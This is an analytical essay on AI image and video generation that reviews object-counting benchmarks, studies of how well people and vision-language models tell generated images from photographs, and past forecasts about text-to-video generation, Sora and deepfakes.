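*GenEval* has the longest series of counting scores. Its counting prompts specify two, three or four objects, as in "a photo of three apples", and an object detector checks the image. *GenEval* reports the scores up to 2023. The last score comes from *RAISE* (2026), a method that repeatedly refines a generator's pictures to meet the prompt's requirements.

| System | Share of counts correct |
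|---|---|
| minDALL-E | 0.12 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.35 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.44 |
| SDXL | 0.39 |
| DeepFloyd IF-XL | 0.66 |
| *RAISE* | 0.95 |

SDXL made more attractive pictures than Stable Diffusion 2.1 but was slightly worse at counting, so a forecaster could not have inferred counting accuracy from attractiveness. The 0.95 counting score is probably higher than a single attempt would get, because the method can try again. But the detector rejects some correct pictures. In *EPIC*'s review, GPT-5.5 accepted 35 of the 41 rejected counting pictures, so a score in the mid-90s may mean almost every picture is right.

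Accuracy still falls as the number rises. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (2025) tested requests for 1 to 15 objects, and the best model, Google's Imagen 3, drew the right number 43% of the time on average. When Yue and Vance asked five open models for 12 to 30 objects, the models drew exactly the right number in 0% to 21% of pictures. The two best, Qwen-Image and a small version of FLUX.2, drew more objects as the number requested rose to 25. FLUX.1-dev drew fewer as the number rose, and its typical picture had one or two objects when the request was for 30.

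*NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested requests for up to 100 objects. Its score is roughly one minus the relative error, so a picture with 20 objects instead of 40 gets 0.5. The full-sized FLUX.2 scored 0.56 on requests for up to 25 objects of one kind and 0.08 on requests for 76 to 100. Half the prompts also asked for flaws such as blur or overlap, which probably lowered the scores. Scores for requests above 50 objects are rough because the people who checked the pictures often disagreed on the count. The test included OpenAI's DALL-E 3, from early 2025, but none of the company's later generators.

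Wadhwa's team also worked out how crowding could cause such a fall. Suppose a picture has room for *M* separate objects and a model puts each of *n* objects in a random place. Objects that land in the same place merge, and the expected number left is

*M* × [1 − (1 − 1/*M*)ⁿ].

The formula predicts that an image with room for 100 objects will lose an average of 0.1 objects when the prompt specifies 5 and 10.5 when it specifies 50, or about a hundred times as many losses for ten times as many objects. It also predicts that a regular arrangement should help. Of the three arrangements that the prompts could specify, grids scored highest, averaging 0.45 compared with about 0.3 for the others. Crowding cannot be the whole explanation, because it would never make FLUX.1-dev draw fewer objects when the prompt specified more.

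Diffusion models draw the right number of objects much more often when they are given the number as a layout instead of a word. Zhao's team put a suitable arrangement into the starting noise and raised accuracy on their grey pictures from 20% to 85%. Yue and Vance started Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from a noisy grid with the right number of objects and got the exact count in 59% of pictures, compared with 4% from the prompt alone.

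A language model can do that planning by writing a program that draws the picture. On the *GenOlympiad* prompts about quantities, which also cover exact angles and instrument readings, GPT-6 Astra passed 41% this way, compared with 17% for Nano Banana Pro and 13% for GPT-Image-2.5. Pictures drawn by program got lower marks for appearance. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's pass rate rose from 13% to 24%. This casts doubt on the 2025 claim that refining the prompt cannot help, though the gain was much smaller than it was for text.

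### Clocks and wine glasses

Two other well-known failures had a simpler cause: nearly all the training pictures looked alike. Advertisements usually show watches at ten past ten because the hands then frame the maker's name and look a little like a smile, according to Newser's summary of a *Popular Science* article. Digital Camera World's *Why are AI-generated images of clocks always set to 10 past 10?* shows three pictures from Adobe's generator Firefly, of a watch on display, a clock in an empty room and a watch on a woman's wrist, and all three show ten past ten.

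Similarly, people rarely fill a wine glass to the brim, and for a long time ChatGPT drew it about half full even when users insisted on a full one. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Why Can’t ChatGPT*, attributed this to the training pictures and suggested asking for a mug instead.

ChatGPT became able to draw a full glass of wine in March 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator. *i asked chatgpt for full glass of wine* (2025) offers two explanations. The new model may have generalized from pictures of other full containers, or OpenAI may have added pictures of brimming wine glasses to its training data. One successful picture is consistent with both explanations. The failure was famous by then, so the second is more plausible than it would be for an obscure prompt.

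The problem with clocks has lasted longer. A personal blog post, *AI Can't Show You The Time... A Lesson in Bias* (2026), says that generators almost never draw any time other than ten past ten, and gives an example from ChatGPT. This is only one user's experience and may not hold for the newest generators. But there is reason to expect clocks to be harder to fix than the full glass, which is one kind of picture that a developer could supply examples of. A clock can show 720 different times to the minute, and the hour hand has to move slightly with the minute hand, so a generator has to learn how the hands move together or see examples of nearly every position.

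## When could people no longer tell generated images from photographs?

In 2019 people already could not tell some generated images from photographs, and in 2026 they could still easily spot others. Their accuracy depends on what the picture shows, whether someone picked it for being convincing, how long they look, how much practice they have had, and whether they know that some of the pictures are generated. Two studies published within a few months of each other found accuracies of 54% and 85%, and both figures are probably right for the images each study used.

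### Accuracy and sensitivity

In most of these studies, people see one image at a time and say whether it is real or generated. Detection accuracy is the share they get right. Guessing gives 50% when half the images are generated, but accuracy also depends on the mix of images and on how suspicious the viewer is. If 90% of the images were generated, someone who answered "generated" every time would score 90% without being able to tell the two kinds apart.

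Psychologists therefore also use a sensitivity index called d′ ("d-prime"). It assumes that each image looks more or less artificial to the viewer, who answers "generated" when the impression passes some cut-off. Over many images, the impressions from photographs form one bell curve and those from generated images form another of the same width. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is

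d′ = z(share of generated images called generated) − z(share of photographs called generated).

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A more suspicious viewer has a lower cut-off, which raises both shares but leaves d′ the same.

An unbiased viewer mistakes photographs for generated images as often as the reverse. At 54% accuracy, d′ is z(0.54) − z(0.46), or about 0.2, and the two curves overlap almost completely. At 85%, d′ is z(0.85) − z(0.15), or about 2.1. A viewer who is 85% accurate is therefore about ten times as sensitive as one who is 54% accurate, a larger difference than the percentages suggest.

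### Faces made by GANs

*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) proposed a standard test of how realistic generated images look. For each generator, 30 paid crowd workers each judged 50 photographs and 50 generated images with no time limit. They knew that half the images were generated, and had qualified by correctly identifying at least 65% of each kind in an earlier test.

The workers were wrong 50.7% of the time on faces 64 pixels square from Nvidia's StyleGAN. They called 38% of the generated faces fake, but also 39% of the real ones, so their d′ was about zero. On faces 1,024 pixels square they were wrong 27.6% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 1.2. The small and large faces came from different collections, so size may not explain the whole difference. Still, by 2019 a generated face could pass as a photograph at thumbnail size but usually not at full size.

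Even the 27.6% error rate depended on a kind of selection, because the team had kept StyleGAN's random inputs close to their average, which makes the faces more typical and less varied. Without this step, the error rate was 19.0%. Generated images of other subjects were much easier to spot. With the best generator of objects, people misjudged about 20% of images in the test with lemons, 7% with French horns and 2% with baseball players.

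Later GANs got better at generating large faces. In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid reported that people could not distinguish generated faces from real ones and found the generated ones more trustworthy. In 2023 Miller and colleagues described what they called AI hyperrealism, in which people judge generated faces to be real more often than actual photographs. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* reports their explanation that generated faces seem more average, more familiar and less memorable, which viewers take as a sign that the faces are real. The effect was strongest for white faces.

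Generated faces are hyperrealistic when people call them real more often than photographs, which is different from being indistinguishable. If people call 60% of generated faces real but only 50% of photographs, d′ is negative, and someone who reversed every answer would beat chance. The faces therefore differ from photographs in some visible way that viewers misread. The deception could fade once people learn what the difference means, which couldn't happen if the images looked the same.

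### A coin flip that was not a coin flip

The diffusion models of 2022 and later could generate images of many more subjects than GANs could. *Seeing is not always believing* (2023) tested 50 people on 100 images, and all the generated images came from Midjourney. Participants recognised 66.9% of the photographs as real and 55.8% of the generated images as generated, which gives a d′ of about 0.6.

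Microsoft's online game "Real or Not" provided a much larger test. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 answers from about 12,500 people in the first week of August 2024. The generated images came from DALL-E 3, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and other systems, and the researchers mixed obvious fakes with difficult ones. Players were right 62% of the time, which the paper describes as slightly better than a coin flip.

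But about two thirds of the images were generated, so a player who always answered "generated" would have scored about 68%, better than the average player. Players still had some ability to tell the two apart, since they spotted 63% of the generated images and, judging by the totals, recognised about 60% of the photographs. Their d′ was therefore about 0.6, the same as in the small study a year earlier.

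Players did best on pictures of people and worst on landscapes and city scenes. But they mistook faces from GANs, the older technology, for real ones more than half the time. Roca and colleagues suggest that people had learned to recognise the polished, studio-like style of Midjourney and DALL-E, while the GAN faces looked like amateur snapshots because the GANs had trained on such pictures. More than 80% of players misjudged three images, all of them real photographs. Only 12.6% thought the most misjudged of these was real. It showed American troops in Afghanistan, with unusual light and helicopter blades frozen by a fast shutter.

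### Viewing time and scene

In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues studied what makes generated pictures of people convincing. They made more than 3,000 images with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion and kept 450 that did not look generated at first glance. More than 50,000 people judged these and 149 photographs. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?*, participants correctly identified 76% of the generated images and 74% of the photographs, which gives a d′ of about 1.3.

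The program randomly varied how long an image stayed on the screen. This matters because people who choose their own viewing time tend to spend longer on difficult images, which can make longer viewing seem to reduce accuracy. Viewing time affected accuracy, as did the complexity of the scene and the researchers' choice of images. Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight that people scrolling through a feed might miss a fake that they would catch if they studied it.

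The images had been selected to exclude obvious fakes, but people still did better than Microsoft's players. This selection was therefore not enough to bring accuracy near chance with the generators of 2024, at least for pictures of people.

### Why one study found 54% and another 85%

In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) tested 165 people on 120 pictures of men and women. The photographs came from a large collection of web images. Pavão used their captions as prompts for Midjourney v7, ran each prompt several times and picked the most realistic results. Over 233 sessions of 20 images, people classified 53.8% correctly on average. The standard error was about one point, so they were probably a little better than chance, but their d′ (a measure of discrimination that is zero at chance) was about 0.2.

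Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found that people told photographs from generated portraits with an average accuracy of 85.2%, based on answers from August 2025. GPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 were each given 70 face photographs, wrote a prompt to recreate each one and generated a portrait from that prompt. Participants practised on four images with feedback, then judged ten photographs and ten generated portraits without feedback. The original analysis has 1,664 participants. A later one, by the same two researchers and two others, has 1,667 and almost the same average. In the later analysis, participants recognised 85.7% of the photographs and 84.7% of the generated portraits, a d′ of about 2.1.

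Selection probably explains much of the gap. Suppose 20% of a generator's pictures are convincing, and people spot those only 50% of the time but spot the rest 90% of the time. They will spot 82% of unselected pictures (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%), but only 50% if a researcher keeps just the convincing ones. Pavão wrote that many of the candidates still looked artificial, and reasonably defended leaving them out because people who post generated pictures also choose the best ones. In this example, someone who makes ten pictures has an 89% chance of getting at least one that is convincing.

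The studies also used different kinds of photographs. All of Kim and Kim's came from one well-known collection of face portraits, so participants may have learned what its pictures look like, partly from the two examples in the practice round. Pavão's came from all over the web and showed people in airports, at restaurant doors and on catwalks.

Practice seems to have mattered less. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, tested people before and after showing them a few labelled examples. Their accuracy on undamaged images rose by only about three or four points, and some of that gain may have come from taking the test twice, so a few examples are unlikely to explain a gap of 31 points.

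The two studies used different generators, so Midjourney's pictures may have been harder to identify. The generator matters, since people in the portrait study spotted about 80% of GPT-4o's faces and 89% of Imagen 3's. Accuracy also varied with age, averaging 88.5% among people in their twenties and 65.9% among those in their sixties. But Pavão thought his participants were probably more familiar with AI than most people, so age or inexperience is unlikely to explain their low score.

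The high accuracy on portraits also suggests that the hyperrealism of generated faces did not last. People called only about 15% of these portraits real, compared with 86% of the photographs. They most often cited a painting-like look and skin texture as cues. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reported a different result, so the 85% accuracy does not apply to all generated faces from 2025.

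### Everyday scenes, news and evidence

Most of the pictures that people need to check are not portraits. Li and colleagues divided 192 people into two groups. One judged scenes of everyday life, and the other judged special scenarios, such as wars, disasters, political events and medical emergencies. Accuracy over the whole experiment was 69.2% for everyday scenes and 59.5% for special scenarios.

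These averages include images that the researchers deliberately degraded. They sent some through messaging apps and social networks two to six times, and printed or displayed others and then scanned or photographed them. On undamaged images, before anyone saw the labelled examples, the two groups scored about 73% and 65%.

Fakes of special scenarios, such as news events, were harder to spot than everyday fakes, such as holiday pictures, but part of this difference may come from the age of the generators. All the fakes of special scenarios came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, two strong generators of 2024, while the everyday fakes included pictures from the first Stable Diffusion models and from GANs.

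In the group with special scenarios, people who had not yet seen the examples could barely tell forwarded fakes from forwarded photographs. They called 23% of the fakes generated, but also 21% of the photographs (d′ below 0.1). Compression removes fine detail from both, so people may be unable to judge a forwarded picture that they could have identified in its original form.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested whether people could tell real photographs from generated ones, using the kinds of pictures submitted in small legal disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food, parcels on doorsteps and receipts. A language model described each of 200 real photographs, and six generators each made one picture from each description, with no selection by the researchers. Overall, 136 people without forensic training were right 64.8% of the time, excluding the 5% of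 answers that were "unsure".

Detection rates varied widely between generators. People spotted 93% of the pictures from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 51% of those from FLUX.2 Max and 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, also known as Nano Banana Pro. Even with the last two, people did slightly better than chance, because they called only 36% of the real photographs generated. Tan and colleagues' description of these two results as indistinguishable from chance is therefore slightly too strong. Sensitivity (d′) was about 0.3 for Gemini's pictures and 0.4 for FLUX's, and an unbiased viewer with that sensitivity would be right about 57% of the time.

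By 2026, unselected pictures of ordinary objects from the best generators were almost as convincing as Pavão's hand-picked pictures of people. Participants also mistook more than half of the real receipts for generated ones, an error that could hurt honest customers who ask for refunds.

### When nobody has warned the viewer

Participants in all these experiments knew that some of the images were fake and were asked to find them. Outside an experiment, people usually look at a picture for what it shows and may never ask whether it is real, so they probably notice fakes less often than the participants did.

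Generated images are also often rarer in everyday use than in a test. Suppose 1 image in 100 is generated, and a viewer is right about 85% of both generated images and photographs. Out of 10,000 images, the viewer will catch 85 of the 100 generated ones but wrongly flag 1,485 photographs, so only about 5% of the flagged images will be generated. The same accuracy may look good in a test with equal numbers of each, but it would be a poor basis for accusing anyone.

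### Machines that judge the same portraits

*Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 vision-language models on 198 of the portraits in June and July 2026. The models saw the same four practice images as people had. The best models tested in June scored 87.1%, about level with people in their twenties and thirties. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. With different sets of practice images, it averaged 92.1%, but it scored 84.5% with one set.

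Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 generated portraits but also mislabeled 23% of the photographs as generated. Its d′, a measure of how well it could tell the two kinds of image apart, was 3.4, far above the 2.3 of people in their twenties. But its accuracy on the original practice set was 88.6%, almost the same as theirs, because it labeled too many photographs as generated.

The lead may not extend to other images. The portraits were made with generators from July 2025 and had been public since August 2025, so newer models may have trained on them. One model, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 87.1% on the portraits but averaged 66.2% across real and generated images in the legal evidence test. In that test, it classified every real photograph correctly but detected only 1% of the fakes from Gemini 3 Pro Image. The legal evidence test provided no labelled examples and used newer generators,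 and either difference could explain the drop.

### Forecasts, and dates for three kinds of image

None of these studies made a dated forecast, though two made predictions without dates, and the 2016 survey of researchers had no question about realistic pictures. In 2023, *Seeing is not always believing* found that people were 11.1 points more accurate on photographs than on generated images, and predicted that future generators would narrow this gap. The gap was 4 points in Pavão's study and 1 point in the portrait study. The prediction came true both where people were almost guessing and where they were right 85% of the time, so the gap was a poor measure of realism.

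In 2025, Roca and colleagues assumed that their 62% accuracy figure from the previous summer already overstated how well people could tell generated images from photographs. Tan and colleagues' results support this for the best generators. But if Roca and colleagues meant all popular generators, they were wrong, because people did much better on the portraits from GPT-4o and Imagen 3.

The table puts the main results on one scale. The d′ values are calculated from each group's average percentages, so they are approximate.

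| Study and images | Generated images spotted | Photographs recognised | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, StyleGAN faces, 64 pixels | 38% | 61% | 0.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues, StyleGAN faces, 1,024 pixels | 72% | 73% | 1.2 |
| *Seeing is not always believing*, Midjourney | 56% | 67% | 0.6 |
| Roca and colleagues, mixed subjects | 63% | about 60% | 0.6 |
| Kamali and colleagues, people, obvious fakes removed | 76% | 74% | 1.3 |
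| Li and colleagues, everyday scenes, undamaged, before examples | 65% | 82% | 1.3 |
| Pavão, people, hand-picked fakes | 52% | 56% | 0.2 |
| Kim and colleagues, portraits from GPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 85% | 86% | 2.1 |
| Tan and colleagues, objects, Gemini 3 Pro Image only | 48.5% | 64% | 0.3 |

People could no longer tell generated faces from photographs at thumbnail size by 2019, and at larger sizes by about 2022. In both cases, the faces came from GANs that made only faces. People did well again at spotting portraits that two popular general-purpose generators made in 2025. A forecast that generated faces would become steadily harder to spot would have been wrong about those years.

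People were still clearly better than chance at telling everyday scenes made by 2024 generators from photographs. They were only slightly better than chance with the strongest generators in the 2026 study, so people probably lost the ability to tell unselected images of this kind from photographs in about 2026, and only for the best systems.

People lost the ability to tell generated images from photographs earlier when the images had been picked to deceive them. By the end of 2025, people looking for fakes were right only 54% of the time when shown the best of several attempts from a commercial generator. A single picture could have fooled most viewers years before that, but studies that report averages cannot show when this first happened.

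## Who expected coherent text-to-video generation before Sora?

Few people had made dated forecasts about text-to-video generation when OpenAI presented Sora on 15 February 2024, and the 2016 and 2019 surveys of researchers had not covered it. The surviving forecasts are mostly about undetectable fake video, and their dates were too early. Sora's minute-long clips probably came sooner than the length of earlier clips suggested. After Sora, traders on Manifold became too optimistic, and most expected realistic video of animals by the end of 2024.

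### From one second to five

In 2016 Carl Vondrick and colleagues built a GAN that generated clips about a second long and 64 pixels square. It covered a few kinds of scene, such as beaches and golf courses, and took no written prompt. OpenAI's technical report on Sora, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), cites this GAN and several later ones, along with recurrent networks (which process frames in order and carry a memory forward), transformers and diffusion models. According to the report, earlier systems were often limited to a narrow subject, short clips or one fixed size, such as four seconds at 256 by 256 pixels.

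Gwern, who settled disagreements in the bet on image generators, keeps a reading list on his website, the *‘video generation’ directory*. None of its titles from 2016 to 2020 mentions generating video from text, but one from 2021 and four from 2022 do. Many of the earlier titles concern video prediction, in which a program continues a real clip. The list reflects one person's reading, but it suggests that text-to-video became an active research topic at about the same time as realistic text-to-image.

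Three of the systems from the autumn of 2022 had different strengths. Meta's Make-A-Video learned what things look like from captioned pictures and how they move from uncaptioned videos, so it did not need a large collection of captioned videos. Google's Imagen Video made high-definition clips of about five seconds. Google's Phenaki could make videos lasting minutes from a series of prompts, but at low resolution. In 2023 the start-up Runway let the public make clips of a few seconds with its generator Gen-2.

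A forecaster in late 2022 who looked only at clip length would have predicted minute-long high-definition clips in the early 2030s. Taking the best clips to have lasted one second in 2016 and five in 2022, length had doubled about every two and a half years. This calculation uses only two points and ignores picture quality, which had improved a great deal over the same period. The hard part was combining length, detail and a wide range of subjects in one system, and Phenaki suggested that length alone was not the obstacle.

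### How Sora keeps its frames consistent

Sora could generate up to a minute of video at up to 1920 by 1080 pixels. It ran diffusion on compressed data, as Stable Diffusion does with pictures, but it processed the whole clip together and compressed time as well as width and height. It cut the compressed video into spacetime patches, each covering a small area for a short time. A transformer, the type of network that large language models use, took in the noisy patches and the prompt and estimated the clean patches.

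This helps keep a dog looking the same after it passes behind a rock. At every denoising step, the patches that show the dog's coat afterwards can use information from the patches that show it before. Both are still rough at that stage, so the two views take shape together. OpenAI reported that Sora often, though not always, kept people, animals and objects consistent after they were hidden or left the frame.

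The connections between patches take a lot of computation. If every patch exchanges information with every other, a clip six times as long has 36 times as many pairs of patches. Compression offsets much of this. Halving the width, height and number of frames leaves an eighth as many patches and about a sixty-fourth as many pairs. OpenAI did not publish how strongly Sora compresses video or how large the network is, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation for Sora.

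Patches also let OpenAI train on videos of any shape and length instead of cropping them all to one size. The same network could learn from photographs, because a picture is treated as a one-frame video. To get enough captioned video, OpenAI trained a separate model to write detailed captions for the whole training set. A GPT language model expands users' short prompts into longer descriptions in the same style.

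Other researchers had already published most of the ideas behind Sora. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that transformers for video, diffusion models for video and diffusion transformers for images all existed before Sora. It calls Sora and another recent paper early examples of combining them. A researcher who followed this work in 2023 could therefore have guessed the combination, but not as easily how much computing power OpenAI would use. The company showed samples generated from the same prompts and starting noise at several stages of training, and they improved markedly as it used more computing power.

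All the evidence at the launch came from OpenAI, which published clips but no success rate. Even the published clips had faults. One shows two pirate ships fighting in a cup. The camera moves until the cup's rim is out of the frame, and then the rim rises out of the waves. OpenAI wrote that Sora got shattering glass wrong, that food did not always change when someone ate it, and that long clips could become incoherent. The February 2024 launch therefore showed that Sora could generate a coherent minute of video, but not that it would do so reliably for users.

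### Forecasts from before the launch

The oldest relevant forecast probably dates from 2016. On Metaculus' *A is in the I of the beholder #1*, subtitled "Wait, is this video for real?", 103 forecasters gave a 63% chance of Yes. It resolved No, for a Brier penalty of 0.40. Two companion questions opened that April, and both also resolved No. Forecasters gave a 41% chance of Yes on Metaculus' *A is in the I of the beholder #2* (2016) and 48% on Metaculus' *A is in the I of the beholder #3* (2016). The average penalty for the three is 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

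The first question's subtitle suggests a test of whether viewers would mistake an artificial video for a real one. It leaves unspecified whether the video had to fool experts or casual viewers, and who would choose it, though these details can determine the answer. The 63% figure is therefore only weak evidence that a small crowd of amateurs expected convincing artificial video too soon.

A later market was closer to text-to-video. In early 2023 Scott Alexander asked Manifold's traders whether AI would be able to make a good feature film from text by 2028. Sora's release raised the market's probability from about 30% to about 40%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024). The probability had fallen considerably between late 2023 and early 2024, shortly before the launch. The ten-point rise was modest, so many traders must have already expected something like Sora, or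 thought that making a good one-minute video was still far from making a good film.

Yann LeCun, the head of Meta's AI research, is the best-known critic of Sora. In The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end*, he objects to OpenAI's idea that video generators could become simulators of the world. He called generating pixels in order to model the world for action "wasteful and doomed to failure". A robot deciding whether to push a cup does not need to predict every reflection on it. LeCun could be right about that even if generated video became perfect, so his criticism is not a forecast that the clips would look bad.

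### "Perfectly real" in six to twelve months

A deepfake is a realistic manipulated video, usually one in which a program has replaced a person's face. Face swapping is easier than text-to-video because a real clip supplies the body, movement and background, which are already consistent from frame to frame, so the program only has to keep the face consistent. Forecasters therefore had good reason to expect convincing deepfakes well before convincing video from text.

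Hao Li, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, made the boldest dated forecast. On 20 September 2019, he said "perfectly real" deepfakes were half a year to a year away, which means between March and September 2020, according to USC ICT's *Half A Year to a Year Away From ‘Perfectly Real’ Deepfakes* (2019). He had earlier expected them in two to three years. Business Insider reports that when CNBC asked about the change, he said recent developments, including the Chinese app Zao, had led him to "recalibrate".

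Zao came out on 30 August 2019 and was the most downloaded app in China's iOS store by the end of that weekend. Users could put their own face on an actor in a film clip with a single photograph. In WBUR's *Perfect Deepfake Tech Could Arrive Sooner Than Expected* (2019), Li called the results very convincing and stressed that anyone could make them. But he also mentioned that the company selected the clips. It could choose ones where the swap worked well, so Zao was better evidence that deepfakes had become easy to make than that they would soon be perfect.

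Li said that even "the best possible algorithm" would be unable to tell a perfect deepfake from a real video. Facebook published the results of a contest for detection software in June 2020, within the period his forecast covered. *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes* (Kahn, 2020) reported that the best entry classified 65% of the videos correctly. If half the videos were fake and the software made both kinds of error equally often, its d′ was about 0.8, a little higher than that of the people who played Microsoft's game with still images.

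So the fakes in the contest still contained traces that software could find, and Li's forecast was wrong about them by his own standard. The contest does not rule out that someone had made a few perfect deepfakes by then. A score of 50% would not have proved him right either. Hwang (2020) explains in *Deepfakes*, a report for a NATO research centre, that detectors often fail on videos unlike those they trained on, so a low score may only mean that the detector is poor.

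Li's earlier estimate of two to three years ran out in September 2022. In February of that year, *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan et al., 2022) described a concern that fake political speeches would "soon" be indistinguishable from authentic recordings. Researchers testing viewers on such videos thus still placed this in the future, so Li's earlier estimate also seems too early, though by less.

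### Bets on a political scandal

Other forecasts were about the effects of deepfakes. In 2018 Tim Hwang, a technology policy researcher who doubted the threat, arranged a wager on whether a significant deepfake would appear by the end of the year, according to The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven’t Destroyed Democracy—Yet*. That December he wrote in *Don't Worry About Deepfakes. Worry About Why People Fall for Them* (Hwang, 2018) that the technology had played no part in that year's US midterm elections. He was betting that it would play no significant part in the 2020 elections either.

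The doubters seem to have been right about 2018, but only narrowly if any political scandal counts. *Deepfakes Go Mainstream*, a review of 2019, connects deepfakes with scandals in Malaysia and Gabon. A genuine video can also cause such a scandal if people refuse to believe it. The same review cites a finding by Deeptrace, a company that sells detection software, that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornography made without the subject's consent. Most of the targets were famous women. The bets about elections therefore concerned a rare use of deepfakes, which were already doing harm elsewhere.

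In his 2020 report, Hwang gave cost as one reason why political deepfakes were rarer than many had expected. A good one could require up to eight graphics processors costing several thousand dollars each, and someone who knew how to train the model. Cruder methods worked well enough. People had slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, to make her seem drunk or ill, and had passed off a photograph from 1978 as one of Ilhan Omar, a congresswoman born in 1982. Hwang expected costs to fall as developers built deepfake methods into simple apps, so he did not predict that deepfakes would stay rare.

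Deepfakes did become common in elections. Tech Brew (2024) quotes an assessment that people used AI maliciously in most major elections that year, but that there was little evidence it measurably changed any result. In the same article, David Evan Harris, who studies AI misinformation at Berkeley, cautioned that the full story might never come out unless governments make the platforms cooperate. A forecast that deepfakes would appear in elections has therefore come true, but it is still hard to judge a forecast that they would swing one.

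The term "deepfakes" may have led forecasters astray. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed fact-checkers, journalists, political consultants and others in Taiwan and India. They found that the term had an outsized influence on which misuse people countering propaganda expected, and so on which countermeasures they prioritized. The 2018 wager likewise focused on one fake video important enough to cause a scandal.

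### Five seconds of an animal

The best record of what people expected from text-to-video after Sora comes from two markets on Manifold. Manifold's *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2025?* asked for a clip that viewers could not distinguish from five seconds of real footage. The main conditions were:

- The clip shows one animal in action, for example a snake slithering or a whale jumping. Standing or walking is not enough.
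- Most of the animal is visible, without snow, smoke or long fur in the way.
- There is more than one such clip, though a company may pick its best results, even if only one attempt in ten succeeds.
- The model has not just reproduced real footage.
- If the clip were one of 20 in a compilation presented as real, fewer than 10% of casual but attentive viewers would suspect it.

The market's creator, who goes by Jacy, did not trade in it and decided the result. The price was 93% at one point after Sora's release, although Jacy had already said that none of OpenAI's clips qualified. Manifold recorded prices of 66% on 20 September 2024 and 48% on 15 December. The market resolved NO at the end of the year, which gives the three prices Brier penalties of 0.86, 0.44 and 0.23.

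The price should have fallen as time passed without a qualifying clip, but it fell too slowly. If traders in September thought a clip was equally likely to turn up on any day, their 66% chance over the remaining 103 days implied only a 16% chance over the last 17. Yet in mid-December they still gave it 48%. OpenAI opened Sora to the public that month, which may have raised their hopes. They may also have expected Jacy to accept a clip that already existed.

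In 2024 faults in Sora's clips decided the result, and a more lenient rule on length or walking would have made little difference. The golden retriever puppies shimmered and warped, and snow hid much of their bodies. The dalmatian, which Jacy thought was the best example, only walked, and it passed through a window blind. In another clip a cat took two steps in a row with the same foot.

The second market, Manifold's *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2026?*, repeated the conditions with a deadline one year later. It resolved NO on 30 January 2026, after Jacy had commented on six of the clips that traders submitted:

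| Clip | Length or kind of movement | Fault in the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian on an obstacle course | No objection | Legs pass through solid objects |
| Wildlife documentary made with Google's Veo 3.1 | Almost all walking; the swimming lasts under five seconds | None named |
| Snake in a grocery store | Very brief | None obvious, but the frame rate may be too low |
| Snake in a desert | Too short, slow and simple | None named |
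| Whale jumping | Under five seconds | Fins probably too stiff |
| Snow leopard attacking a goat | Probably too short | The goat moves like a rag doll |

The conditions mattered much more this time. Jacy did not criticize the movement of the desert snake and thought the documentary had some of the best movement he had seen, but they failed because they were too short or showed the wrong activity. In his comments, Jacy required more than five seconds of the right kind of movement, which is stricter than the five-second clip required by the original wording.

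Nobody ran the test with 20 clips and casual viewers, and Jacy had said from the start that it was not a strict requirement. Instead, one attentive person examined each clip knowing that it was generated, which is a harder test to pass than the one in the conditions. In the studies of still images, people looking for fakes also mistook more than 10% of the real photographs for generated ones. If people watching animal videos do the same, real footage of a snake could fail a 10% limit once they know to look for fakes.

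The technology's limits still contributed to the second market's NO resolution. One trader posted links to about two dozen Sora clips. Jacy, who did not watch them all, asked for a few good ones and suggested snakes as an easy subject, but no one produced a clip that satisfied him. This is some evidence that the technology fell short, though traders had little reason to spend days trying, since the most successful one earned only 563 units of Manifold's play money. The market would probably have resolved YES if its condition had accepted three seconds of simple movement.

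### Short, long and undetectable clips

There are too few forecasts about short clips to tell whether most people were surprised by them. Researchers had generated recognisable clips of a few seconds from text by the end of 2022, half a year after DALL-E 2 generated realistic pictures from text. Anyone who had seen DALL-E 2's pictures and knew of the earlier work on video could have predicted these clips, so a prediction made in 2022 would not have required much foresight.

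Long clips are a better test of foresight because errors accumulate, as they do in long text. If faults are independent, 87% of a generator's one-second stretches must be clean for half of its five-second clips to be clean, but almost 99% must be for half of its one-minute clips. OpenAI's selected examples from 2024 do not show that Sora was near that level, and the company listed incoherence in long clips as a common failure. Hardly anyone seems to have predicted that a model would generate one coherent minute of video by 2024, though that prediction would have come true. Users could not yet rely on getting such a clip that year.

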